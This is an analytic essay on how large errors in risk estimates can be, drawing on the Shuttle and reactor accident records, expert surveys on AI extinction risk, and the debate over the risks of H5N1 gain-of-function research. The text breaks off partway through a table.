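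Parts of an analysis are easier to test than its final result. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 groups used computer models to predict how ammonia dispersed in field trials from the 1980s and 1990s, in which researchers released the gas and measured its concentration. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, a summary by a committee on atmospheric dispersion modelling, reports that the groups submitted 27 sets of results. Slides by HSE (2022), Britain's workplace safety regulator, show that some predictions from two types of model agreed well with the measurements, but outliers gave an overall spread of one to two orders of magnitude. Most of these models tended to predict too little ammonia far from the source in some trials.

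These errors are in estimates of concentrations after a known release, so they exclude uncertainty about whether a release happens. Testing an estimated accident frequency requires a record of accidents, and two technologies have a record long enough to be informative.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

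The Shuttle made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

The observed rate is 1 in 68, which would make the managers' figure about 1,500 times too low. With only two losses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Even at 1 in 560, the managers' figure was about 180 times too low.

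The average also combines early flights with later ones on which NASA had corrected known faults. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., 2011) uses 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme, and puts it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If this is right, management's figure was about 10,000 times too low when Feynman wrote, and the engineers' 1 in 100 was ten times too low. The recalculated early risk may be too high, however, because the Shuttle completed its first 24 flights without a loss, which had only an 8% chance of happening at a constant risk of 1 in 10.

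The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied almost as widely. Feynman reports failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management, 1 in 10,000 from an engineer at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from NASA's own engineers and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The organisations with more reason to want a reliable engine tended to give lower figures, so the model of unbiased, independent errors would not describe these estimates well.

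The failure rate of past rockets was closer to the Shuttle's record than management's estimate was. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He also found a NASA document that treated the need for safety as evidence of safety, arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily close to 1.

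### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have a longer record, but people disagree about how to count it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one core melt so far.

| What counts as an event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Observed ÷ predicted |
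|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| These and Chernobyl (1986) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Melted cores in those accidents, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| These and partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 8 |

Each count can be defended. The 1975 study analysed two American plants cooled by ordinary water, which were very different from Chernobyl's reactor and the early designs at Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent. A count that excludes those accidents should also exclude the operating years of similar reactors, which would raise the first rate somewhat. There is less reason to exclude the accidents when estimating how often nuclear power leads to melted fuel, since each operator presumably thought its own design was safe.

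At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors. Counting three cores is correct for the average rate per reactor, but the three events are not independent evidence. If accidents occurred independently at a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 26% chance of two or more in that many reactor-years and an 8% chance of three or more. When accidents are counted instead of cores, the record is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction.

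By any count in the table, the 1975 figure was too low by less than a factor of ten. This error is much smaller than the Shuttle managers' error, but it is an average over several hundred reactors. Most of the accidents could have come from a few plants that were far riskier than calculated, while the calculated risks for the others were roughly right or even too high.

A committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. It could not determine whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The European reliability exercise later compared different teams' estimates and found that they also understated uncertainty.

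The record provides little evidence about newer designs, some of which have calculated core-damage frequencies below one in a million per year. Under the 3/n rule, even 20,000 reactor-years without an accident would exclude only rates above about one in 6,700 per year.

### The shape of the tail

The typical size of the errors does not show how common the largest ones are. In the ASSURANCE figures with common assumptions, the highest estimate for the truck unloading arm is about 500 times the teams' geometric mean, and the highest for the truck's tank is about 100 times the mean. No estimate is below the mean by more than a factor of about 30. This could indicate a heavy tail on the high side, or these two accidents could just be unusually hard to analyse.

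The sample is too small to decide. Its 63 figures come from only six teams, which had persistent leanings and shared some of their data. A sample of seven or eleven teams would usually not contain an error that occurs once in a thousand analyses.

Scientific measurement provides much larger samples. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, dividing the difference between them by their combined stated uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve and scientists stated their uncertainty correctly, a difference of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Such differences were up to 100,000 times more common, or about one in 17 comparisons.

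Bailey found that Student's t-distributions fitted the differences well. Many of the fitted distributions were close to the Cauchy distribution, which is a Student's t-distribution with a tail index of 1 and has no defined mean. He suggests that mistakes and unknown problems produce power-law errors because researchers find and remove them much as engineers remove faults from complex systems.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared earlier estimates with later, more accurate values for physical measurements and for projections of population and energy use. He found that the errors had tails closer to an exponential than to a bell curve. He attributed this to some researchers overlooking a source of error and so stating too small a standard deviation, which makes the pooled errors a mix of bell curves of different widths.

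In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that physicists had repeatedly understated the uncertainty of their results. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from Birge's by about four times his stated uncertainty.

The distributions describe how large errors are relative to their stated uncertainty, not how many orders of magnitude they span. Birge's error was large relative to its stated uncertainty, but it was only one part in 18,000. Applying these results to risk estimates requires assuming that risk analysts misjudge their own uncertainty in a similar way.

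Suppose an analyst estimates a probability and states that its log error has a standard deviation of half a decade, a factor of about 3. The table shows the chance that the estimate is too low by at least 2.5 decades, a factor of about 300. In the last three rows, the distribution's scale parameter equals the stated standard deviation.

| Actual distribution of the log error | Chance of being at least 300 times too low |
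|---|---|
| Normal, with uncertainty stated correctly | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 1 in 300 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 130 |
| Cauchy | 1 in 16 |

Replacing the normal distribution with any of the last three distributions changes the answer by a factor of more than 10,000, while switching among those three changes it by a factor of less than 20.

Risk analysts may do better or worse than these figures suggest. Bailey compared measurements with each other, so his distributions don't include errors that all laboratories shared, and the ASSURANCE results likewise can't show errors common to all the teams. Physicists can also repeat a doubtful measurement with better instruments, as they did with the speed of light within a decade of Birge's review, but analysts estimating the risk of a rare accident seldom get a comparable correction.

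## How widely do experts differ on extinction and AI catastrophe?

Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against past cases, because there are none. Researchers can only measure how much informed people disagree, which sets a minimum for the largest error among their estimates. If one person says 20% and another says 0.2%, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

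### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most detailed figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament's two groups as specialists in risks to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%.

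Individual answers varied far more than these medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) pooled the answers of the specialists and superforecasters and reported percentiles as annual risks. The percentiles below are converted back to the total risk from 2023 to 2100.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 5th to 95th, in decades | 10th to 90th, in decades (approximate) |
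|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 in 100,000 | 2.2% | 49% | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| AI | 1 in a million | 1.0% | 37% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1.0% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The last column assumes that the logs of the answers follow a bell curve, which makes the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile 78% as wide as the range from the 5th to the 95th. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because the 95th percentile is only 1.6 orders of magnitude above the median, while the 5th is 4.0 below it. Part of the reason for this asymmetry is that a probability can't exceed 100%, which is two orders of magnitude above 1%. The highest answer was 92%, and the lowest nonzero answer was one in 100 billion.

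The long lower tail makes the lowest answer in a small group very hard to predict. In a random group of ten of these forecasters, there is a 40% chance that at least one put the risk of AI extinction below one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than the median.

The two groups disagreed most about the near future.

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
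|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

This fits the general pattern that experts tend to disagree more when probabilities are smaller. Surveys that collect estimates only for the whole century may therefore understate how much experts disagree about risk over the next few years, the period that matters to a developer deciding whether to release a system.

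Debate did little to close the gap. Participants read background material that included earlier expert estimates, explained their reasoning, argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Institute later compared their short-range forecasts with events and found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and the long-range risk they had predicted. Experts who worried about AI and those who didn't had made very similar short-range forecasts, so the results could not show which side was right.

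The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These figures differ by a factor of 167, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

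### Answers of zero

Some tournament participants gave a probability of exactly zero, 7 of 163 for AI and 10 of 161 for nuclear war. Most of those who answered zero were superforecasters. Zero has no logarithm, and if the true probability is above zero, an answer of zero is too low by infinitely many orders of magnitude. Grilo left these answers out of the percentiles, on the view that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, but supposed that the forecasters meant an astronomically low probability.

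Leaving out the zeros makes the group's answers look closer together than they were. If the zeros count as the lowest answers, the 5th percentile for nuclear extinction becomes zero, and the range above it, measured as a ratio, becomes infinite. The 10th percentile stays above zero because fewer than a tenth of the answers were zero, which is a good reason to prefer the 10th-to-90th percentile range.

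Replacing each zero with a small number keeps every answer, but the measured spread can depend heavily on the number chosen. Suppose the non-zero answers on AI have a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, as their percentiles would imply under a bell curve. Replacing the seven zeros with one in a million raises the standard deviation to 1.8, while using one in a quadrillion raises it to 3.1.

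Zeros are also common among AI researchers. An October 2023 survey of 2,778 of them included several questions about extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of the 1,321 who gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. On a logarithmic scale, 70% is 1.1 orders of magnitude above the median, but 0% is infinitely far below it. Kauk's chart plots every answer of 0.1% or less on its bottom line, so the zeros are visible but one in a thousand looks the same as one in a billion.

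Some of these zeros may come from rounding. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.4% and answers in whole percentages will write 0%. If the true probability is 10%, rounding turns an estimate 25 times too low into one infinitely too low.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys show how much the answer depends on which catastrophe the question describes. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

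| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold.

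The same panel gave a median probability of 62% for a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This is 12 to 62 times the figure for the larger catastrophe by the same year, depending on the speed of progress. Changing the threshold for harm can change the median more than tenfold, even among the same people in the same month.

Another study asked 272 AI experts about 24 types of risk from AI over the next five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies stay on their current course. Dangerous AI capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%, although the highest estimate in a ranking is also the most likely to be too high. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even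 if nobody died, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's much lower 0.08–1% for 2030.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees, leading figures in AI safety and related fields. The 59 whose answers became public gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports higher estimates from the audience at a public event at Harvard, whose answers to a similar question had a mean of 50.5% and a median in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the gap between the audience's answers and the researchers' 5% to several causes, including an audience that chose to attend, changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress.

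*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew the arguments. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to study its safety, in which case teaching the others would change their estimates less.

### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect of survey design came from the answer format. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample instead completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

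| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Each median fell by almost six orders of magnitude. By comparison, even if individual errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the lowest of a hundred independent estimates is typically five orders of magnitude too low.

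Neither answer is obviously better. Asking for a percentage may lead people to consider only whole numbers from 1 to 99, while showing them a list of very rare events may lead them to look for an answer near the bottom of that list. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. A clearer test would give two groups the same examples and ask one for percentages and the other for odds.

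The experiment tested only members of the public. The effect may be much smaller for specialists, who often already have settled views, and for superforecasters, who regularly work with probabilities. Even a smaller effect would matter, however. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of 100, it would be 0.03%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey of AI researchers framed its extinction question. The results from the public make this concern more credible, but they don't show whether the framing raised or lowered the researchers' answers, or by how much.

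### Figures from AI developers

Several heads and senior scientists of AI laboratories have publicly stated a probability of AI catastrophe. The table combines the quotation from Amodei, personal estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and a statement reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

| Person | Position | Date | Probability | Outcome |
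|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Quoted in 2025 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | Listed in 2025 | 10–30% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta at the time | Listed in 2025 | Below 0.01% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | 9 September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

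Amodei and Hubinger work for the same company and give similar figures, but for different events. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years at over 10%. That is more pessimistic than a 10% chance of Amodei's outcome, a catastrophe for civilisation that some people could survive and that has no deadline. Hubinger's figure is also at least twice the expert panel's median for a less severe event by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's.

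The full list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes eleven people, from LeCun at below 0.01% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Their probabilities span at least four orders of magnitude, but only one without LeCun, because the other ten all gave figures of 10% or more. The odds implied by those ten figures still span about four orders of magnitude, because 99.9% leaves a far smaller chance of survival than 10% does.

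LeCun's figure is also less precise than it looks. He reportedly declined to give an exact number and said that AI was less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. If the chance of extinction from an asteroid this century is about one in a million, his upper limit is 0.0001%, one-hundredth of the listed figure.

### What "low" can mean

Verbal ratings are even harder to compare. Financial Express reports that Hubinger called the risk from currently available AI models low. For a risk that could kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, "low" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

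| Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |

If five companies each rated the risk of their next model as "low", nobody could tell which had the lowest estimate or how far apart the estimates were. A regulator with a limit of 1% could not tell which companies met it.

Comparisons with other dangers also don't give a probability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Someone who thought every other threat had a probability below one in a million could agree with him and still put the risk from AI at one in 100,000.

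Verbal scales in surveys hide differences between very small probabilities. When Rethink Priorities asked members of the public in 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction within ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely", the lowest option. Some may have been thinking of 1% and others of one in a billion.

### Where most AI estimates lie

Many published estimates for AI catastrophe lie between 1% and 50%, a range of 1.7 orders of magnitude. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents to the 2023 researcher survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperforms humans at every task. The correction that Ord and colleagues propose for flawed arguments barely changes such estimates.

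The correction matters much more for the lowest estimates. A forecaster might put the risk of AI extinction at one in a million but allow a 1% chance that the tournament's median of 1% is right. That possibility alone adds one in 10,000 to the risk, a hundred times the original estimate.

Selection still matters within the narrower range. If 1% and 50% were the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the median would be about 7% and the standard deviation 0.66 orders of magnitude. The lowest of ten independent estimates would then typically be about ten times below the median. So even a group with no extreme sceptics could include someone who put a 7% risk at 0.7%.

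### Shared evidence among developers

That calculation assumes independence, which is unrealistic for AI developers because they read the same research, test their models in similar ways and hire from one another. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic within three years. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling on the US government to support international work on deliberately pacing AI development.

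Language models are an extreme example of how shared sources can produce agreement. Kauk put the researchers' extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a spread of only 0.65 decades. If the logs of the answers follow a bell curve, the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about 0.5 decades. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably repeat what people have written. Asking 241 models therefore provides much less evidence than asking 241 people who formed their views separately.

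Human developers have more varied sources than language models do, but we don't know how correlated the developers' errors are. A positive correlation would make their lowest estimate less extreme but wouldn't remove the error they share.

Resignations could also make a laboratory's staff look less worried. If the people with the highest estimates tend to leave, the average among the remaining staff will fall even if nobody changes their mind and no new evidence appears. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's decision to stay, however, shows that a high estimate doesn't always lead to a resignation.

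Shared errors can make estimates too low or too high. If every developer overlooked the same possible failure and estimated the risk at a fifth of its true value, they would agree on 10% when the true risk was 50%. They could also agree on 10% when the true risk was 2%, if they all relied on the same overly pessimistic argument.

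## What happened when the lowest estimate came from a laboratory that wanted to proceed?

Most experts who give a probability of AI catastrophe don't publish the steps behind it, so it is hard to tell where they disagree. In a dispute over influenza research between 2014 and 2016, the researchers did publish their steps. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, had created versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. He argued that such work could help predict and prevent pandemics. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker would start one. In October 2014, the US government paused its funding for this kind of research while it considered the risks and benefits.

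### Three estimates in one unit

The main estimates all started from the same record. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens reported eleven infections among their staff, four of them in laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, divided those four by 2,044 laboratory-years and got 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have an 18% chance of at least one escape over ten years. They considered the 0.2% rate too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels.

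Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 1–30%. For their worst case, they took an escape rate of 2.4% a year from an official assessment of a planned centre for livestock diseases in Kansas. That gives a 91% chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories in ten years, which they multiplied by 30% to get a 27% chance of a pandemic. The 27% is too low on their own assumptions, because there would be 2.4 escapes on average and each could start a pandemic. If the escapes are independent, the chance is 51%.

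The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security researcher Thomas Inglesby multiplied the 0.2% by a 5–60% chance of uncontrolled spread. According to a summary by Daniel Rozell, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, this gave a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They also used figures from a US government institute whose staff had three known infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time year. This gave a 0.05–0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year.

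Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. The table converts the estimates to chances per laboratory-year.

| Estimate | Infection of a worker | Further spread | Meaning of "further spread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | At least 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Pandemic |
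| Klotz and Sylvester | At least 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,700 | Pandemic |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in a million | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | Onward transmission from the worker |

Figures from different columns are not comparable, since most infections would not start a pandemic. The last column also mixes two events. Rozell describes Fouchier's figure as the rate of pandemics, but Fouchier called it the rate of infections with onward transmission. This may matter little in practice, because Fouchier started from his critics' 5–60% chance of uncontrolled spread and reduced it. It matters more that he estimated the risk from one laboratory with unusual safeguards, while his critics estimated the risk from an average one.

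Fouchier's range is about 40 million times (7.6 orders of magnitude) lower than the range implied by Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures of 0.2% and 5–60%.

### Fouchier's calculation

Fouchier began with the chance that one person with access to the laboratory becomes infected in a year, then reduced it in several steps.

| Step | Factor | Result per person-year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | – | Below 1.4 in 100,000 | Data: no infections with viruses in 70,000 person-years |
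| Extra safeguards and training | ÷ 10 | 1.4 in a million | Assumed |
| Vaccination | × 0.35 | 5 in 10 million | Data: 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | × 0.2 | 1 in 10 million | Data: 80% effectiveness with early treatment |
| Chance of onward spread | × 0.05 to 0.6 | 5 to 60 in a billion | His critics' range |
| Less virus shed by the worker | ÷ 100 | 5 to 60 in 100 billion | Assumed, with reference to earlier studies |
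| Quarantine | ÷ 100 | 5 to 60 in 10 trillion | Assumed: one contact or none instead of about 100 |
| Poorer spread than pandemic flu | ÷ 2 | 2.5 to 30 in 10 trillion | Assumed, after experiments in ferrets |

The last row runs from 0.25 in a trillion to 3 in a trillion. With ten people, the upper end becomes 3 in 100 billion per year, or once every 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, noting that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

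The four reductions he assumed multiply to 200,000. The remaining factor of about 200 between his estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's comes from vaccination (2.9), drugs (5), counting less than one infection instead of four (4), and having ten people with access instead of the average 34 (3.4). Without the four assumed reductions, his method would give between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 170,000 per laboratory-year.

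Fouchier was open about much of this. He wrote that nobody had an exact figure for the effect of individual safeguards, that he assumed the factor of 10, and that the 70,000 person-years included work at other safety levels, which makes the rate too low. He still called the results conservative, because he thought each safeguard probably worked better than he had assumed.

### The critics' objections

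Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's estimate. He had excluded infections with bacteria but still counted the years of work on bacteria. Even with his total number of years, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit three times higher. They also cited known infections from high-security laboratories in other countries and evidence that laboratories underreport infections.

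They called the factor of 10 for safeguards arbitrary, but agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for them. Their 0.2% figure was already based partly on workers who had received vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing it again for those measures would count the same protection twice. They thought that drugs and a vaccine would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if the laboratory noticed the infection early and the drugs and vaccine both worked against the altered virus.

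Three of Fouchier's reductions (drugs, less shedding and quarantine) depend at least partly on someone noticing the exposure. Together they reduce the risk 50,000-fold. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed and none of the three helped in those cases, they would reduce the risk only tenfold. The final risk would then be 5,000 times higher, or about once every 7 million years, even if every other number in the table were correct.

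Safeguards in Fouchier's laboratory also can't protect people elsewhere from material that has left it. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent material out of a secure laboratory, mistakenly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated.

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that the claim that the viruses would spread poorly between people conflicted with the purpose of the research. Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that if only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but warnings based on such strains would be wrong three times out of four.

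They also cited the correction that Ord and colleagues propose for the chance that an argument is flawed, but did not calculate it. If there is a one in a thousand chance that Fouchier's analysis is wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest pandemic estimate is right, that alone adds 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year to the estimated risk, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

### One factor of ten thousand

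Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year for the sake of argument. At that rate, 30 laboratories working for ten years have a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz then assumed that an infection has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. This gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. Replacing the 10% with Fouchier's highest figure for onward spread lowers the total to about one expected death for the whole programme.

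The evidence for either figure was weak. None of the eleven infections reported in the United States led to further transmission, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven cases without transmission are compatible with any chance of transmission up to about 24%, and none of the infections involved a virus. Klotz supported his 10% partly with a range of 5–15% from the same study. But in the passage he and Sylvester had quoted a year earlier, that range was the chance that an escape goes undetected, not the chance that it causes a pandemic.

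Fouchier, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), complained that Klotz had given no reason for raising the chance of onward spread from about 1 in 100,000 to 10%. He also objected to Klotz's figure of 30 laboratories, saying that just over a handful had done such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* gives a count of 14 as of 2017. Using six laboratories instead of 30 would lower Klotz's result by a factor of five, whereas using 1 in 100,000 for onward spread would lower it by a factor of 10,000.

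Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that safety measures could not rule out deliberate theft. He did not revise his estimate. He answered that the CDC incidents had not infected anyone and that historical data did not reflect the safeguards in laboratories like his.

### An independent assessment

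The US National Institutes of Health paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent analysis, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) describes the four parts of the analysis, which covered accidents, attacks on laboratories, misuse of published information, and benefits.

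Klotz quotes the draft's section on accidents in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). The consultants knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza, over 20 years. For illustration, they assumed that three infections had gone unnoticed, and calculated that the 100 laboratories would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. This is a probability of 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 75,000 per laboratory-year.

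The draft put the chance that an infection with seasonal influenza leads to a pandemic at about 0.4%. That is 12 to 150 times lower than the estimates used by Lipsitch and Inglesby, but at least 130 times higher than Fouchier's. Klotz thought the draft's figure should be about 50 times higher. He still used it to estimate the risk for bird flu adapted to spread between mammals, in a laboratory with the stricter precautions used for SARS, and got 1.8 in 10 million per laboratory-year. This is 6,000 times Fouchier's highest figure, although Klotz considered it too low.

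*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises Gryphon's results as a 0.002–0.1% annual chance that an accident in such research anywhere in the United States causes a pandemic. Gryphon estimated that about 40 American groups did or could do this research. Dividing by 40 gives an annual chance of 1 in 2 million to 1 in 40,000 per group. This range overlaps with the one Fouchier's method gives without his assumed reductions, but the overlap only weakly supports either estimate because Gryphon had to guess the infection rate.

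Gryphon's work did not establish the true rate. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the government asked their firm for a measure of absolute risk, but that missing data forced them to provide a relative one. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents, and they borrowed most rates of human error from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They found that human error was the main source of risk. In one set of scenarios, the chance that someone would respond wrongly to an airflow alarm was about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. Better equipment can therefore remove only part of the risk, unless it also prevents people's mistakes from causing harm.

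### Chance, interest or better safeguards

Fouchier, who gave the lowest estimate, wanted to do the work. He declared that he was active in the field, held a related patent, and received research funding from the European Union and the US government. He concluded that it was "sensible and acceptable" to restart. Under a limit of one in a million per laboratory-year, his estimate would pass by a factor of more than 30,000, while the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby would be 100 times the limit.

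This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but chance is not the only possible explanation. Fouchier's highest figure is roughly five orders of magnitude below the middle of Gryphon's range. Suppose, for illustration, that the middle of that range is the correct risk for an average laboratory. At least four explanations could then account for the gap.

| Explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Chance, with errors of one order of magnitude | The lowest of ten estimates would be this low about once in 350,000 cases |
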